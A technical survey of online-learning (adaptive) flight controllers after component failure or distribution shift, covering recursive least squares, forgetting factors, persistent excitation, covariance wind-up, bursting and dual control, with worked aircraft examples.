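# Safe operation of online-learning controllers after distribution shift or component failure

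## What these controllers do and what it means for one to be safe

An online-learning controller changes its own parameters during operation, using data from that operation. Most of the theory goes by the older name of adaptive control. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces it to the 1950s, when high-performance aircraft began to fly in conditions too varied for any single autopilot setting. If a control surface jams or a drone loses a rotor, a controller that can learn within seconds how the damaged machine responds may still be able to land it safely. But adaptation can also make control worse, and an adaptive autopilot contributed to the fatal loss of an X-15 research aircraft in 1967. The safety question is what anyone can prove or demonstrate about such a controller when the machine breaks or enters conditions it has not operated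 in before.

### One feedback loop

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) describes feedback control as a repeating cycle in which the controller senses what a machine is doing, compares this with the desired behaviour, computes a correction and applies it. For example, an aircraft's pitch rate, written q, is how fast its nose is rotating up or down, in degrees per second. A gyroscope measures q, a computer compares it with the rate the pilot wants, and a motor moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail that pushes the nose up or down.

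Engineers call the machine under control the plant. Here the plant is the aircraft together with its elevator, motor and gyroscope, so a burnt-out motor counts as a change in the plant. The state is the set of quantities that, together with the future inputs, let one predict the motion. *Stability and Performance Analysis for SISO Incremental Flight Control* (2020) uses a standard model of a DA-42, a light twin-engined aircraft, with two states: the pitch rate and the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The input is the elevator's deflection. Wind gusts are disturbances, which are influences on the motion that the controller does not set.

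One state makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose that

dq/dt = a·q + G·δ + d

where δ is the elevator deflection in degrees (positive when it raises the nose), d is the effect of gusts, and G is the control effectiveness: how much, and in which direction, the elevator changes the motion. Let a = 1 per second, so that without control any pitch rate would grow, as it does in some fighter aircraft. Let G = 20, so that one degree of elevator changes the pitch rate by 20 degrees per second, every second. The pilot wants zero pitch rate, and the controller sets δ = −0.15·q. In still air this gives dq/dt = q − 3q = −2q, and the pitch rate loses 63% of its value every half second.

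Now most of the elevator tears off and G drops to 5. With the control rule unchanged, dq/dt = q − 0.75q = +0.25q, so the pitch rate doubles every 2.8 seconds. Raising the gain from 0.15 to 0.6 would restore the old response.

### Fixed, scheduled and adaptive controllers

A fixed controller keeps its gain of 0.15, which still stabilises the aircraft until the elevator has lost two thirds of its effectiveness. A designer can often get more margin with a different gain. Robust control means choosing fixed settings that work across a stated family of plants. The DA-42 analysis, for instance, checks its design against errors of 30% either way in each parameter, but a torn elevator can easily change a parameter by more than that.

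A scheduled controller looks up its gain in a table, usually by airspeed and altitude. In *Adaptive Control*, Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) class this as open-loop adaptation because nothing checks whether the new gain has helped. They warn that it can fail when the relation between the measurements and the plant changes. The torn elevator changes this relation without immediately changing airspeed or altitude, so the table still returns a gain of 0.15.

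An adaptive controller, by contrast, measures how well the loop is performing and adjusts the gain accordingly. Indirect adaptation estimates the plant and computes the controller from that estimate, here by setting the gain to 3/Ĝ, where Ĝ is the estimate. Direct adaptation skips the plant model and uses the difference between the actual and desired response to move the gain from 0.15 towards 0.6. The two methods overlap, because one can often rewrite the plant model so that the controller's gain is the unknown to estimate.

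Both routes rely on certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the current estimate were true. While Ĝ is still 20 and G is 5, the controller applies a quarter of the elevator it needs, and the rule doesn't make it more careful when the estimate is poor. Landau and colleagues call the principle ad hoc because the estimates are wrong during adaptation and may stay wrong afterwards, so there is no general reason to expect the scheme to work, and each design needs its own analysis. The principled alternative is dual control, which the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum proposed in 1960. A dual controller weighs the value of probing the plant against the risk of acting on a bad estimate. The calculation is too complicated to implement except in very simple cases, which seems to be largely why certainty equivalence is still used.

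Some designs come with strong proofs. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (Fisher and Annaswamy, 2025) combines direct adaptation with later optimisation for a linear plant with constant but unknown parameters. It proves a probabilistic form of boundedness without requiring deliberate test signals or a controller already known to stabilise the plant. The proof assumes, among other things, a known range for the unknown parameters. For a single elevator, this means knowing the sign of G and a minimum size for it. The assumption can hold for a partly torn elevator, but not for one that has come off completely (G = 0).

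Adaptation also takes time. Landau and colleagues simulated a plant whose natural frequency fell from 1 to 0.6 radians per second partway through the run. An ordinary fixed controller performed badly after the change, but a robust fixed controller, which had been slightly slower before it, remained acceptable. Adding adaptation to the ordinary controller restored its old performance after a transient, but left a fast residual oscillation because the estimator was fitting a second-order model to a third-order plant. With the same adaptation, the robust controller had no such oscillation and a lower initial peak. They advise doing the robust design first. This seems right for a damaged aircraft, because the fixed part of the design has to control it until adaptation takes effect.

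### Three kinds of change

The value of G can go out of date for quite different reasons that people often confuse. One is slow drift, in which the plant itself changes over minutes or years as fuel burns off or bearings wear, usually slowly enough for an estimator to follow.

Another is entry into a region of states that the aircraft has not visited before. Aerodynamic forces grow with the square of airspeed, so slowing from 70 to 50 metres per second roughly halves G. *L1 Adaptive Control for Switching Reference Systems* (2021) studies this case for a transport aircraft on approach, where the same elevator deflection produces less and less pitching moment as the aircraft slows. The plant has not changed, but G is the slope of a curved relation at one point, and the aircraft has moved along the curve. This is a clear case of distribution shift, a change in the conditions or states the controller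 meets, so that past data no longer represent them.

Abrupt component failure changes the plant itself. A torn elevator lowers G. A jammed surface is worse, because its effectiveness drops to zero while its fixed deflection keeps pushing the aircraft to one side.

An estimate of G alone cannot separate these causes, since G can halve because the aircraft is slow or because it is damaged. The cause affects how the controller should use old data. When the aircraft speeds up again, the old value of G returns, and a table or a stored model could have supplied it. After a failure, the stored data no longer describe the aircraft. A failure also tends to throw the aircraft into attitudes that nobody has flown, so the plant and its operating region change within the same few seconds.

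*An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026) gives an example of an abrupt failure. A rudder sticks at a fixed deflection 1.5 seconds into the run. The model's predicted accelerations gradually diverge from the measured ones, and once the gap passes a threshold, the controller starts to update its model. After a short transient, the remaining control surfaces compensate for the stuck rudder and tracking recovers. Recovering tracking is only one of several things that "safe" might mean.

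### Four guarantees

Write x for the state, |x| for its size, and e for the tracking error, the difference between the actual and the desired output. The four guarantees that matter most are these:

- Bounded signals: for every starting size α there is a number β such that, if |x| is at most α at the start, it stays below β at all later times. β can depend on α, and it can be enormous.
- Ultimate boundedness: there is a single number B, the same for all starting points, and for each starting point a time T after which |x| stays below B for good.
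- Convergence of the tracking error: e(t) tends to zero as t tends to infinity, while all signals remain bounded.
- Never leaving stated limits: the designer writes the limits down as a set of permitted states, and every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it at every later instant. The technical name is forward invariance.

The definition of bounded signals follows *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (2025). *On Boundedness of Quadratic Dynamics with Energy-Preserving Nonlinearity* (2025) defines ultimate boundedness slightly more strictly, with T depending only on how far from zero the system starts. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe convergence with bounded signals as the standard goal of adaptive control.

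Applied to the same error, the first three guarantees run from weakest to strongest. An error that converges to zero eventually stays below any positive B, so it is also ultimately bounded. An ultimately bounded error is also bounded, because it can exceed B only for a finite time, and a continuous trajectory cannot become infinite in that time. Staying within limits is the strongest of the four for safety, because only it requires the state to remain within limits fixed in advance at every instant. It does not imply convergence, however, since an aircraft could move around inside its limits forever without settling.

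The available guarantee depends on the kind of change. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that proofs of exact convergence for constant parameters do not carry over to varying ones, but that a bounded rate of variation yields an ultimate bound. It also distinguishes stability from safety, using the example of a stable robot that passes through an obstacle on the way to its goal.

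For example, suppose the elevator tears while the aircraft is pitching up at 10 degrees per second, the pilot wants zero, and the wing breaks above 20 degrees per second. The estimate Ĝ stays at 20 for four seconds and then jumps to the correct value of 5. During those four seconds the pitch rate grows as 10·exp(0.25t) and reaches 27.2 degrees per second, which is above the wing's limit. It then shrinks as fast as it did before the failure, and eight seconds after the failure it is below 0.01.

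Every signal in this trajectory is bounded, the pitch rate eventually stays inside any band around zero, however narrow, and the tracking error converges to zero exponentially. The elevator deflection also never exceeds about 16 degrees. A proof of the first three guarantees would be correct, even though the wing would have broken 2.8 seconds after the failure.

Real tests show similar but less dramatic early errors. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) reports flights from NASA's Learn-to-Fly project in which engineers deliberately reduced an aircraft's natural roll stability. Tracking errors were large at first, but the aircraft had room to oscillate, and the oscillations died down, at least for a time, as the controller updated its models. In the physical experiments of *Neural Barriers* (2026), an adaptive controller designed to stay within limits still violated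 them when the dynamics changed drastically, because its model of the change was too crude.

### Three time scales

Whether the wing survives depends on how long the estimate stays wrong. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) reviews adaptive designs that proved unstable for reasons nobody had seen at first. Any adaptive loop involves three time scales: that of the closed loop, that of identification (the time the controller takes to learn the plant), and that of the plant's own variation. Adaptive control is most reliable when these are well separated, with the closed loop fastest and the plant's variation slowest.

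In the example, the closed loop has a time constant of half a second. Identification might use the last twenty seconds of data, and fuel burn might change the aircraft over an hour. The estimate hardly changes in the time the loop takes to settle, so an engineer can analyse the loop at each moment as if its gain were fixed. The estimate is also never far out of date, because the aircraft changes so slowly that identification can keep up.

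This arrangement does not work after a sudden failure, which changes the plant instantly and makes the state diverge at a speed set by the loop. The controller has 2.8 seconds to correct its estimate before the wing breaks if G is 5, but only one second, or two time constants of the original loop, if G is 2. Identification therefore has to run nearly as fast as the closed loop.

When the estimator adapts this quickly, the gain changes while the loop is still responding to its previous value. The engineer can no longer treat the gain as fixed, and has to analyse the estimator and aircraft as a single nonlinear system. The estimator also has less data to work with. At 100 measurements a second, it gets 50 samples in half a second, compared with 2,000 in twenty seconds. If the noise is independent from sample to sample and the manoeuvres are equally vigorous, the typical error of the estimate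 is about six times larger. The shorter window also makes it harder to average out fast motions that the model omits, such as the bending of the fuselage.

Multiple-model adaptive control can shorten identification by preparing for failures in advance. The designer stores several plant models, each with its own controller, and the system switches to the controller whose model best fits the latest measurements. Landau and colleagues recommend this method for large and rapid changes, where ordinary indirect adaptation often produces unsatisfactory transients. Choosing among a few stored models should take less data than estimating a new one from scratch, provided that one of them resembles the damaged plant.

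## Estimating a local model from a stream of measurements

A bank of stored models covers only the failures its designers anticipated. For any other failure, the controller must estimate from its own measurements how the damaged plant responds, usually by fitting a small linear model and updating it with every sample.

### The incremental model

Write the plant as dx/dt = f(x, u), where x is the state, u is the input and f is an unknown function. Near the state x₀ and input u₀ of a moment ago, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

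f(x, u) ≈ f(x₀, u₀) + F·(x − x₀) + G·(u − u₀)

where F and G are the slopes of f with respect to the state and the input. Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, turn this into something a computer can fit. They take x₀ and u₀ from the previous sample, so that x − x₀ becomes Δx(k) = x(k) − x(k−1), and they replace each derivative with the change over one sampling period T, divided by T. The result is an incremental model, which predicts the next change in state from the last changes in state and input:

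Δx(k+1) ≈ Δx(k) + T·(F·Δx(k) + G·Δu(k))

For the aircraft with a = 1 and G = 20, sampled 100 times a second, this becomes Δq(k+1) = 1.01·Δq(k) + 0.2·Δδ(k). Tearing the elevator reduces the 0.2 to 0.05 but doesn't change the 1.01. *Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (2025) also models the angle of attack but uses only four coefficients, partly because its pitch-rate equation has no term for the angle of attack.

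Fitting the model to changes between samples removes anything that stays constant, such as a steady gust or the constant force from a jammed control surface, so the estimator has fewer unknowns. It also increases noise, because the difference between two readings has twice the noise variance of one reading.

The derivation also drops the higher-order terms of the expansion. *Model-Free Incremental Adaptive Dynamic Programming Based Approximate Robust Optimal Regulation* (2021) criticizes earlier incremental methods for doing so without considering the effect on the controller. Li and van Kampen rely on fast sampling to keep these terms small. But fast sampling also makes the changes between samples small compared with the sensor noise, a problem their analysis leaves out because it assumes noise-free measurements.

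### Recursive least squares

Let φ be the list of known changes (Δx, Δu), θ the list of unknown coefficients and y the next measured change, so that y = φᵀθ plus noise. Recursive least squares (RLS) keeps the estimate θ̂ that minimises the sum of squared prediction errors over all past samples, where an error m samples old counts λ^m times as much as a new one. The forgetting factor λ is a number just below 1. RLS stores no past data, only θ̂ and a matrix P, the covariance, which describes how uncertain each combination of coefficients still is. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics*, give the update in four lines, which for one output are:

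ε(k) = y(k) − φ(k)ᵀθ̂(k−1)

K(k) = P(k−1)φ(k) / (λ + φ(k)ᵀP(k−1)φ(k))

θ̂(k) = θ̂(k−1) + K(k)ε(k)

P(k) = (P(k−1) − K(k)φ(k)ᵀP(k−1)) / λ

The first line is the old model's prediction error. The gain K sets how far that error moves each coefficient, and it is large where P is large. The third line applies the correction. In the last line, the subtraction shrinks P in the direction the new sample measured, and the division by λ then inflates P in every direction. The update is easier to understand through the inverse, P(k)⁻¹ = λP(k−1)⁻¹ + φ(k)φ(k)ᵀ, which represents the information stored so far. At λ = 0.99, 1% of that information is lost with each sample, and the sample adds new information only in the direction in which the state and input have just moved.

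With a forgetting factor of λ = 1, old samples keep their full weight, and the gain shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. If a component failed after 10,000 samples, the estimator would need another 10,000 before the new data counted for half of the estimate. With λ below 1, the memory is about −1/ln λ samples, as *Passive Identification of Unequal Phase Grid Impedances by Phase-Domain Source Cancellation* (2026) calculates for an estimator on an electricity grid. This gives about 99 samples at λ = 0.99 and 9 at λ = 0.9.

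### One failure at two forgetting factors

Suppose that the control effectiveness is the only unknown, that it falls from 1 to 0.2, and that each input change has size 1 and a random sign. After n samples from the drop, the old data still have a share λⁿ of the total weight, so the estimate is on average 0.2 + 0.8·λⁿ. The estimate comes within 0.05 of the new value after about 276 samples at λ = 0.99 and about 26 at λ = 0.9, which take 2.8 seconds and 0.26 seconds at 100 samples a second.

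The faster estimate is noisier. If each measurement has noise variance σ², the variance of the estimate settles at σ²(1−λ)/(1+λ), which is 0.005σ² at λ = 0.99 and roughly ten times larger, 0.053σ², at λ = 0.9. With σ = 1, the typical error at λ = 0.9 is 0.23, which is larger than the effectiveness itself, and the estimate would have the wrong sign about a fifth of the time. *Performance Enhancement of the Recursive Least Squares Algorithms with Rank Two Updates* (Stotsky, 2025) describes the choice of λ as a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

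The slower setting is often fast enough to restore stability. The aircraft in the earlier example, whose gain is 3/Ĝ, becomes stable again once Ĝ falls below three times the true G, which is 0.6 here. At λ = 0.99, the estimate reaches that value after 69 samples. By then, a pitch rate of 10 degrees per second has grown to about 11.6, well below the 20 that breaks the wing. This holds only if the elevator keeps moving enough to give the estimator useful data.

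In Li and van Kampen's general bound, the new error is at most λ·m(k−1)/m(k) times the old one, plus the change in the true coefficients. Here m(k) is the smallest eigenvalue of P(k)⁻¹, the information in the worst-known direction. With one coefficient and steady excitation, m stays constant and the error shrinks by a factor λ per sample, as above. With no excitation, m shrinks by a factor λ and the error stays the same. For several coefficients, the proof mistakenly sets the size of P(k−1)⁻¹ equal to its smallest eigenvalue instead of its largest, so the bound can fail and the overall error can grow for a while as the estimator learns.

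### Persistent excitation

Persistent excitation is the condition that signals vary enough, in enough directions, to determine every parameter. In the definition of Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, there must be a window length W and positive constants α and β such that, at every time t,

αI < ∫ φφᵀ dτ < βI, integrated from t to t + W

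where I is the identity matrix. Every window, however late, has to contain at least a fixed amount of movement in every direction of φ.

Large movements alone do not satisfy this condition, because feedback ties the signals together. While the aircraft's controller applies δ = −0.15·q, δ changes in proportion to q, so φ stays on a single line. The data then determine only the combination a − 0.15·G. When the elevator tears, this combination goes from −2 to 0.25. Both the true plant (a = 1, G = 5) and a plant with an intact elevator and a = 3.25 fit that value. A controller designed for the second plant would raise its gain to 0.26 instead of 0.6, and the real aircraft would settle about six times more slowly than intended. The new gain does move φ onto a different line, which provides the second equation needed to determine a and G separately. Adaptation therefore produces some excitation,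 but only while the gain is changing.

Weaker conditions can be enough if the plant stays fixed. *On sparsity and directional forgetting in adaptive control* (Ogri, Satharasi and colleagues, 2026) defines finite excitation, which requires enough movement in every direction over just one interval. A controller that stores data from that interval can keep learning from them, but after a failure it needs a new informative interval.

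RLS without forgetting always keeps some regularization toward its initial guess, so it converges only if the information in the weakest direction grows without limit. In *Recursive Least Squares with Fading Regularization for Finite-Time Convergence without Persistent Excitation*, Lai, Panagou and Bernstein (2025) fade this regularization to zero, so the data need to cover every direction only once. If the regularization reaches exactly zero at some sample, the error does too. The theorem assumes noise-free data and constant coefficients, so it applies better to learning a model of a new aircraft than to relearning the model after damage.

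### Covariance wind-up

Steady, level flight provides almost no excitation. With φ = 0, the update reduces to P(k) = P(k−1)/λ, so at λ = 0.99 the covariance grows about 23,000-fold in 1,000 samples, a growth engineers call covariance wind-up.

In the one-coefficient example, P is 0.01 under steady excitation and about 230 after ten quiet seconds. Suppose the elevator then moves by 0.1 and the measurement contains an error of 0.1. The error shifts the estimate by 0.7, whereas before the quiet period it would have shifted it by 0.0001.

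Gu and colleagues produced an extreme case by simulating a wheeled robot with slip and friction. They used a Koopman model, which is linear in chosen functions of the state. Many of these functions were close to zero except near one spot on the ground, so most were not excited at any given time. After 5,000 samples at λ = 0.98, the size of P had reached 2.5 × 10⁴⁶. Repeated division by 0.98 explains most of this growth, since it would take an unexcited direction from its starting value of 100 to about 7 × 10⁴⁵. The average one-step prediction error was 1.95, compared with 0.013 for a model that never adapted. When a predictive controller used the model from the same estimator, the standard optimisation solvers failed at every step.

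### Bursting

A loop can also fail without wind-up, because the estimate can drift in directions that the data do not determine. Anderson's review of failures in adaptive control explains this with a first-order plant, dy/dt = −c·y + b·u. The controller should make the output y approach a set-point r at rate d. Certainty equivalence gives

u = ((ĉ − d)·y + d·r) / b̂

where b̂ and ĉ are the estimates. At a constant set-point, y and u are constant and the plant equation reduces to c·y = b·u. The data therefore identify only the ratio b/c, and every pair of estimates with that ratio fits perfectly. Putting such a pair into the controller gives the true closed loop:

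dy/dt = −(bd/b̂)·(y − r)

The output can rest exactly at r for any value of b̂, so neither the tracking error nor the prediction error reveals a wrong estimate. But the closed-loop pole, the rate at which a deviation grows or decays, is −bd/b̂. If b = c = 1 and d = 2, the correct estimate b̂ = 1 gives a pole of −2, and deviations die out. If noise makes the estimates drift to b̂ = ĉ = −0.5, their ratio is still correct, but the pole is +4 and any deviation grows 2.7-fold every quarter of a second. The growing signals then provide excitation, the estimates recover and the output returns to r. Excitation then disappears and the drift resumes. This pattern of long calm periods interrupted by sudden large oscillations is called bursting.

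*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves that the problem extends to a wide class of estimators. The main requirements are that the estimator converges when its data are exciting and undisturbed, and that its estimates change at a finite speed. Tsakalis picks any wrong coefficients θ₀ and makes the signals so small that a tiny disturbance can account for the difference between θ₀ and the true coefficients. The measurements then match θ₀ exactly, and the estimator converges to it. As soon as a large signal arrives, the error becomes large. Its worst-case size depends on the size of that signal and on the range of coefficients the estimator allows, and it does not fall to zero as the disturbance shrinks.

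Tsakalis also considers a plant that changes during a quiet period. Without excitation, the change does not show up in the prediction error, and the burst comes at the next manoeuvre, even if there is no disturbance. This could happen to an aircraft whose elevator loses effectiveness in smooth cruise. The proofs allow worst-case inputs, so they show what behaviour cannot be ruled out but give little indication of how often it occurs.

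Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* describes two more causes of bursting. The first can occur without noise. The plant has a constant offset that the model omits, so the estimator adjusts a coefficient to account for it. The loop still has a steady state with the output at the set-point, but in the paper's numerical example this state becomes unstable once the offset exceeds about 95% of the set-point. The second cause is sensor noise that reaches the controller's coefficients through the estimator. In a simple linear loop with a decay rate of 1, the variance of the output becomes infinite when the intensity of the coefficient noise exceeds 2. A small forgetting factor makes noise-driven bursting more likely because it lets more noise into the estimate.

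### Remedies and their costs

Projection keeps the estimate within a range fixed in advance. Restricting b̂ to between 0.5 and 2 keeps the pole in Anderson's example between −4 and −1, so the loop cannot become unstable in this way. However, the range must include the true value for the damaged plant as well as the healthy one. A narrow range may exclude the true value after a failure, but widening it allows larger bursts, by Tsakalis's result.

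Freezing adaptation prevents both drift and wind-up. *Passive Identification of Unequal Phase Grid Impedances by Phase-Domain Source Cancellation* updates its estimate only when a measure of excitation exceeds a threshold. Gu and colleagues freeze only P when the prediction error is small, and keep correcting θ̂. With the localised functions, this reduced prediction error by 77% compared with freezing both. However, the threshold is hard to choose. The same value triggered freezing on 98% of samples with the localised functions and 3% with the polynomials. In closed-loop control with the polynomials, freezing P raised the average tracking error from 0.195 to 36.3. After a failure, a frozen estimate also keeps describing the healthy plant until there is enough excitation to reveal the damage.

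Covariance resetting sets P back to a large value when the controller detects a possible change. If the reset happens exactly at the failure, the estimate after 26 samples depends almost entirely on new data. Its typical error is then 0.2σ and still falling, which is lower than with either forgetting factor in the example. But resetting needs a reliable failure detector, because a false alarm discards good data and makes the estimate fluctuate as much as wind-up does.

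Variable forgetting changes λ during operation. *Taylor-Informed Predictive Cost Adaptive Control for Quadrotors with Online Gravity-Trim Adaptation* (2026) computes λ from recent prediction errors. Another approach is to reduce forgetting when information runs low, but Ogri and colleagues found a flaw in one such rule from earlier work. In their example, excitation continues in one direction and stops in the other. The rule turns off forgetting to preserve information in the weak direction, so information in the strong direction accumulates without limit. Capping the information restores forgetting, but in all directions at once, which can erase the estimator's information about the weak direction.

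Directional forgetting discounts old data only in directions where new data arrive. Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, prove upper and lower bounds on the covariance for one such method that hold without persistent excitation. With directional forgetting, however, coefficients in unexcited directions keep their values from before the failure. It can also be less accurate than ordinary RLS when ordinary RLS is working. In Gu and colleagues' robot with polynomial functions, it roughly doubled the one-step prediction error, although it reduced the closed-loop tracking error from 0.195 to 0.136. Ogri and colleagues build directional forgetting into a controller and prove that its tracking and estimation errors are ultimately bounded under a weakened excitation condition. Their proof assumes the control effectiveness is known, so it does not cover the torn elevator.

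*Adaptive Koopman Predictive Control without Persistent Excitation via Matrix Normal Invariant Priors* (Lazar, 2026) replaces forgetting with a step that moves the estimate back toward a stored model θ₀. After each measurement update, the estimate θ̂ becomes θ₀ + ρ(θ̂ − θ₀) and the covariance P becomes ρ²P + (1−ρ²)Q, where ρ is slightly below 1 and Q is a fixed matrix. P then always lies between (1−ρ²)Q and Q, so it can't wind up or vanish. Lazar also proves a bound on the estimation error that holds for any sequence of signals.

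Lazar tested this on an extended version of the bursting example, where the plant changed while the set-point was constant. After the change, the median tracking error was 0.046 without adaptation, 0.0089 with ordinary RLS and 0.0030 with the new method. Freezing P did almost as well, at 0.0032. Lazar tuned every method on simulations of the same plant changes, which an engineer could not do for an unforeseen failure. In a simulated power station before any fault, the new method was less accurate than RLS (0.050 against 0.030 degrees).

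The proof guarantees less than the simulations show. For one coefficient and ρ = 0.99, it allows an error about seven times the distance between the true plant and the stored model, whereas an estimator that never adapted would have an error equal to that distance. The proof therefore rules out divergence but doesn't show that learning improves the estimate. After a permanent failure, the stored model stays wrong. If the true effectiveness is 0.2 and the stored value is 1, the estimate drifts toward the stored value during quiet flight, rising from 0.2 to 0.71 in one second at 100 samples a second. In the earlier example, any estimate above 0.6 makes the loop unstable. The method seems best suited to temporary changes, unless the controller can replace the stored model after a failure.

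### Probing a damaged plant

The remaining remedy is to add excitation on purpose. Li and van Kampen add probe noise to the control input of their simulated aircraft and make it track a varying reference. A gentler probe requires many more samples. Suppose measured pitch acceleration has a noise of 5 degrees per second squared, and the controller must estimate a G of 5 to within about 1. A one-degree elevator probe takes 25 samples, or a quarter of a second. A 0.2-degree probe takes 625 samples, or 6.25 seconds, during which the damaged aircraft's pitch rate would grow almost fivefold under the old gain.

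Dual control, which the first section introduced, treats this as a single optimisation problem. Suppose that an input u produces an output G·u plus noise of variance σ², and that the controller wants the output to equal r. If G has estimated mean Ĝ and variance P, the expected squared error is

(Ĝu − r)² + P·u² + σ²

If the gain G has estimate Ĝ and variance P, the expected squared error between the target r and the output Gu is (r − Ĝu)² + Pu². Certainty equivalence minimizes only the first term, which gives u = r/Ĝ. Minimizing both terms gives u = Ĝr/(Ĝ² + P), which is smaller because a larger input amplifies the uncertainty in G. With Ĝ = 0.6, P = 0.36 and r = 1, the input falls from 1.67 to 0.83.

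The controller also learns less from the cautious input. After one measurement, the variance of G becomes Pσ²/(σ² + Pu²). With σ² = 0.25, this is 0.07 for the larger input and 0.18 for the smaller one. If the estimate of G becomes so uncertain that the controller hardly moves the input, the controller learns almost nothing and the estimate stays uncertain. A dual controller would plan several steps ahead and accept some extra error now to get a better estimate later.

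Recent methods approximate this trade-off. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) predicts how each candidate input would change the controller's uncertainty about the best operating point. The expected tracking cost includes that uncertainty, so minimising this cost rewards useful probing without a separate exploration term. *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) instead adds an explicit exploration objective, such as the predicted covariance, and optimises it only over inputs that keep the predicted state within a band around the planned path.

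After a failure, the controller uses the same actuators to probe the aircraft and to steady it. It may need all the remaining control authority to stop the aircraft from diverging, and probing uses some of it. The early divergence provides excitation because the surfaces have to move a lot. But if the controller steadies the aircraft, the excitation fades, perhaps before the estimate is good enough for the next manoeuvre.

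Naveed and colleagues' method probes only when it is safe to do so. At each planning step, it computes a cautious backup trajectory that stays within limits for every parameter value in a known range. It then considers more informative trajectories that rejoin the backup and rejects any that could leave the limits or exceed a cost budget. From the rest, it picks the one with the best predicted reduction in uncertainty, with a preference for short ones. If none qualifies, the vehicle follows the backup. They demonstrate the method on simulated quadrotors with uncertain parameters. The safety guarantee requires the true parameters to lie within the known range and a backup to exist at the start. A lost rotor could violate both requirements, and the controller would then have to regain control before it could probe safely.

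## How far a model that fits the data can be trusted

When the estimator has had enough excitation and predicts each new measurement well, its local model is accurate for the motion that produced the data. But the controller will use that model to produce new motion. How accurate the model remains depends on how far the state moves, how fast the signals vary, and how much the controller changes.

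### Distance in state

The incremental model is based on a Taylor expansion that omits the remainder. For a function f of one variable, the size of the remainder is at most ½·M·(x − x₀)², where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative of f between x₀ and x. If M stays the same, doubling the distance between x₀ and x quadruples this bound.

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, simulates a plant in which a large nonlinearity is easy to miss:

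x(k+1) = 1.05·x(k) + 0.15·x(k)³ + u(k) + w(k)

Here x is the angle of a joint in radians and w is noise with a standard deviation of 0.025. At x = 0.3 the cubic term contributes 0.004, about a sixth of the noise, so a linear model fits well. At x = 2 it contributes 1.2, more than half the linear term. With the control u = −0.6·x, the linear model predicts that every deviation shrinks by more than half at each step, but in the real plant, deviations above about 1.91 radians grow.

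An incremental model moves x₀ to the latest sample each time, which keeps the distance from x₀ short. Around x = 2, a step of 0.1 leaves a remainder of only 0.009. But the estimator fits the slopes to all the samples in its memory, so its accuracy depends on how far the state has moved over those samples. The slope of this plant is 1.05 at x = 0 and 2.85 at x = 2, and an estimator with samples from around both points in its memory will return a value in between. Moving x₀ also does not reveal a nonlinearity that the aircraft has not reached yet, such as a stall.

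### Frequency

Unmodelled dynamics are behaviour of the plant, often fast, that the model has no parameters to describe. An elevator motor, for example, takes time to follow its command. If the lag is 0.1 seconds, the motor's response to a sinusoidal command at 1 radian per second is 0.5% smaller than the command and 6 degrees behind it. At 10 radians per second the response is 29% smaller and 45 degrees behind, and at 30 it is 68% smaller and 72 degrees behind. Gentle manoeuvres contain little motion above 1 radian per second, so a model that omits the lag fits them almost perfectly.

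The delay is usually the more dangerous part, because a correction that arrives half a cycle late adds to the deviation it should remove. In Rohrs' counterexample, described in the section on stability proofs, dynamics of this kind destabilise standard adaptive controllers.

### The controller that was running

In an example from Anderson's review of failures in adaptive control, a model fits well under one controller and badly under another. The model is dy/dt = −y + u, or P₁ = 1/(s+1) as a transfer function, where s stands for differentiation. The true plant also has a motor lag of 0.1 seconds, so its transfer function is P₂ = 1/((s+1)(0.1s+1)).

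Without feedback, both outputs rise to 1 after a unit step in the input and never differ by more than 0.077. With feedback u = K·(r − y), where r is the set-point and the gain K is 1, both outputs settle at 0.5 without overshoot and stay within 0.063 of each other. An engineer could reasonably accept P₁ on this evidence.

At K = 100 the model predicts dy/dt = −101y + 100r, which settles within a few hundredths of a second and does not overshoot. The plant obeys

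0.1·d²y/dt² + 1.1·dy/dt + 101·y = 100·r

Its damping ratio is 11/(2√1010) = 0.17, so it overshoots by exp(−π·0.17/√(1−0.17²)), or about 58%, and rings at five cycles per second.

Add a further lag of 0.02 seconds, perhaps from a sensor. The closed loop is now stable only if all the roots of

0.002s³ + 0.122s² + 1.12s + 1 + K = 0

have negative real parts. For a cubic with positive coefficients, this requires the product of the two middle coefficients to exceed the product of the two outer ones, which gives K < 67.3. At K = 100 the oscillation doubles in size about every 0.4 seconds. At K = 1 the extra lag has almost no visible effect.

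So a good fit under the old controller does not justify a large change of controller. Whether a change is large depends on the whole loop. After the elevator tears, correct adaptation keeps the product of G and the gain at 3, so the loop is about as fast as before and the lags matter no more than they did. If a noisy estimate of G is far too small, the controller sets the gain too high, the product becomes large, and stability depends on lags that could not be detected in the data.

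### When a learned controller changes its own data

Lippi splits the problem into three errors. The closed-loop identification error arises because a baseline controller must stabilize an unstable plant during data collection. The controller's inputs to the plant respond to disturbances, so the learner may attribute the effect of a disturbance to an input. For example, an elevator that moves to counter a gust can look weaker than it is. The action error arises in deployment, when the learned controller moves the plant into states that are rare or absent in its training data. The tracking error remains when the controller keeps learning, because the best parameters change with the states the plant visits.

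In Lippi's experiment, a baseline controller first made the cubic plant follow a sine wave of amplitude 0.3 for 150 samples. Lippi then trained a small neural network on what the baseline left uncorrected, added its output to the baseline's, and commanded much larger movements. Although the network had fitted its training data with a mean squared error of 0.0001, the system diverged in 64 of 100 runs when the network's weights were frozen.

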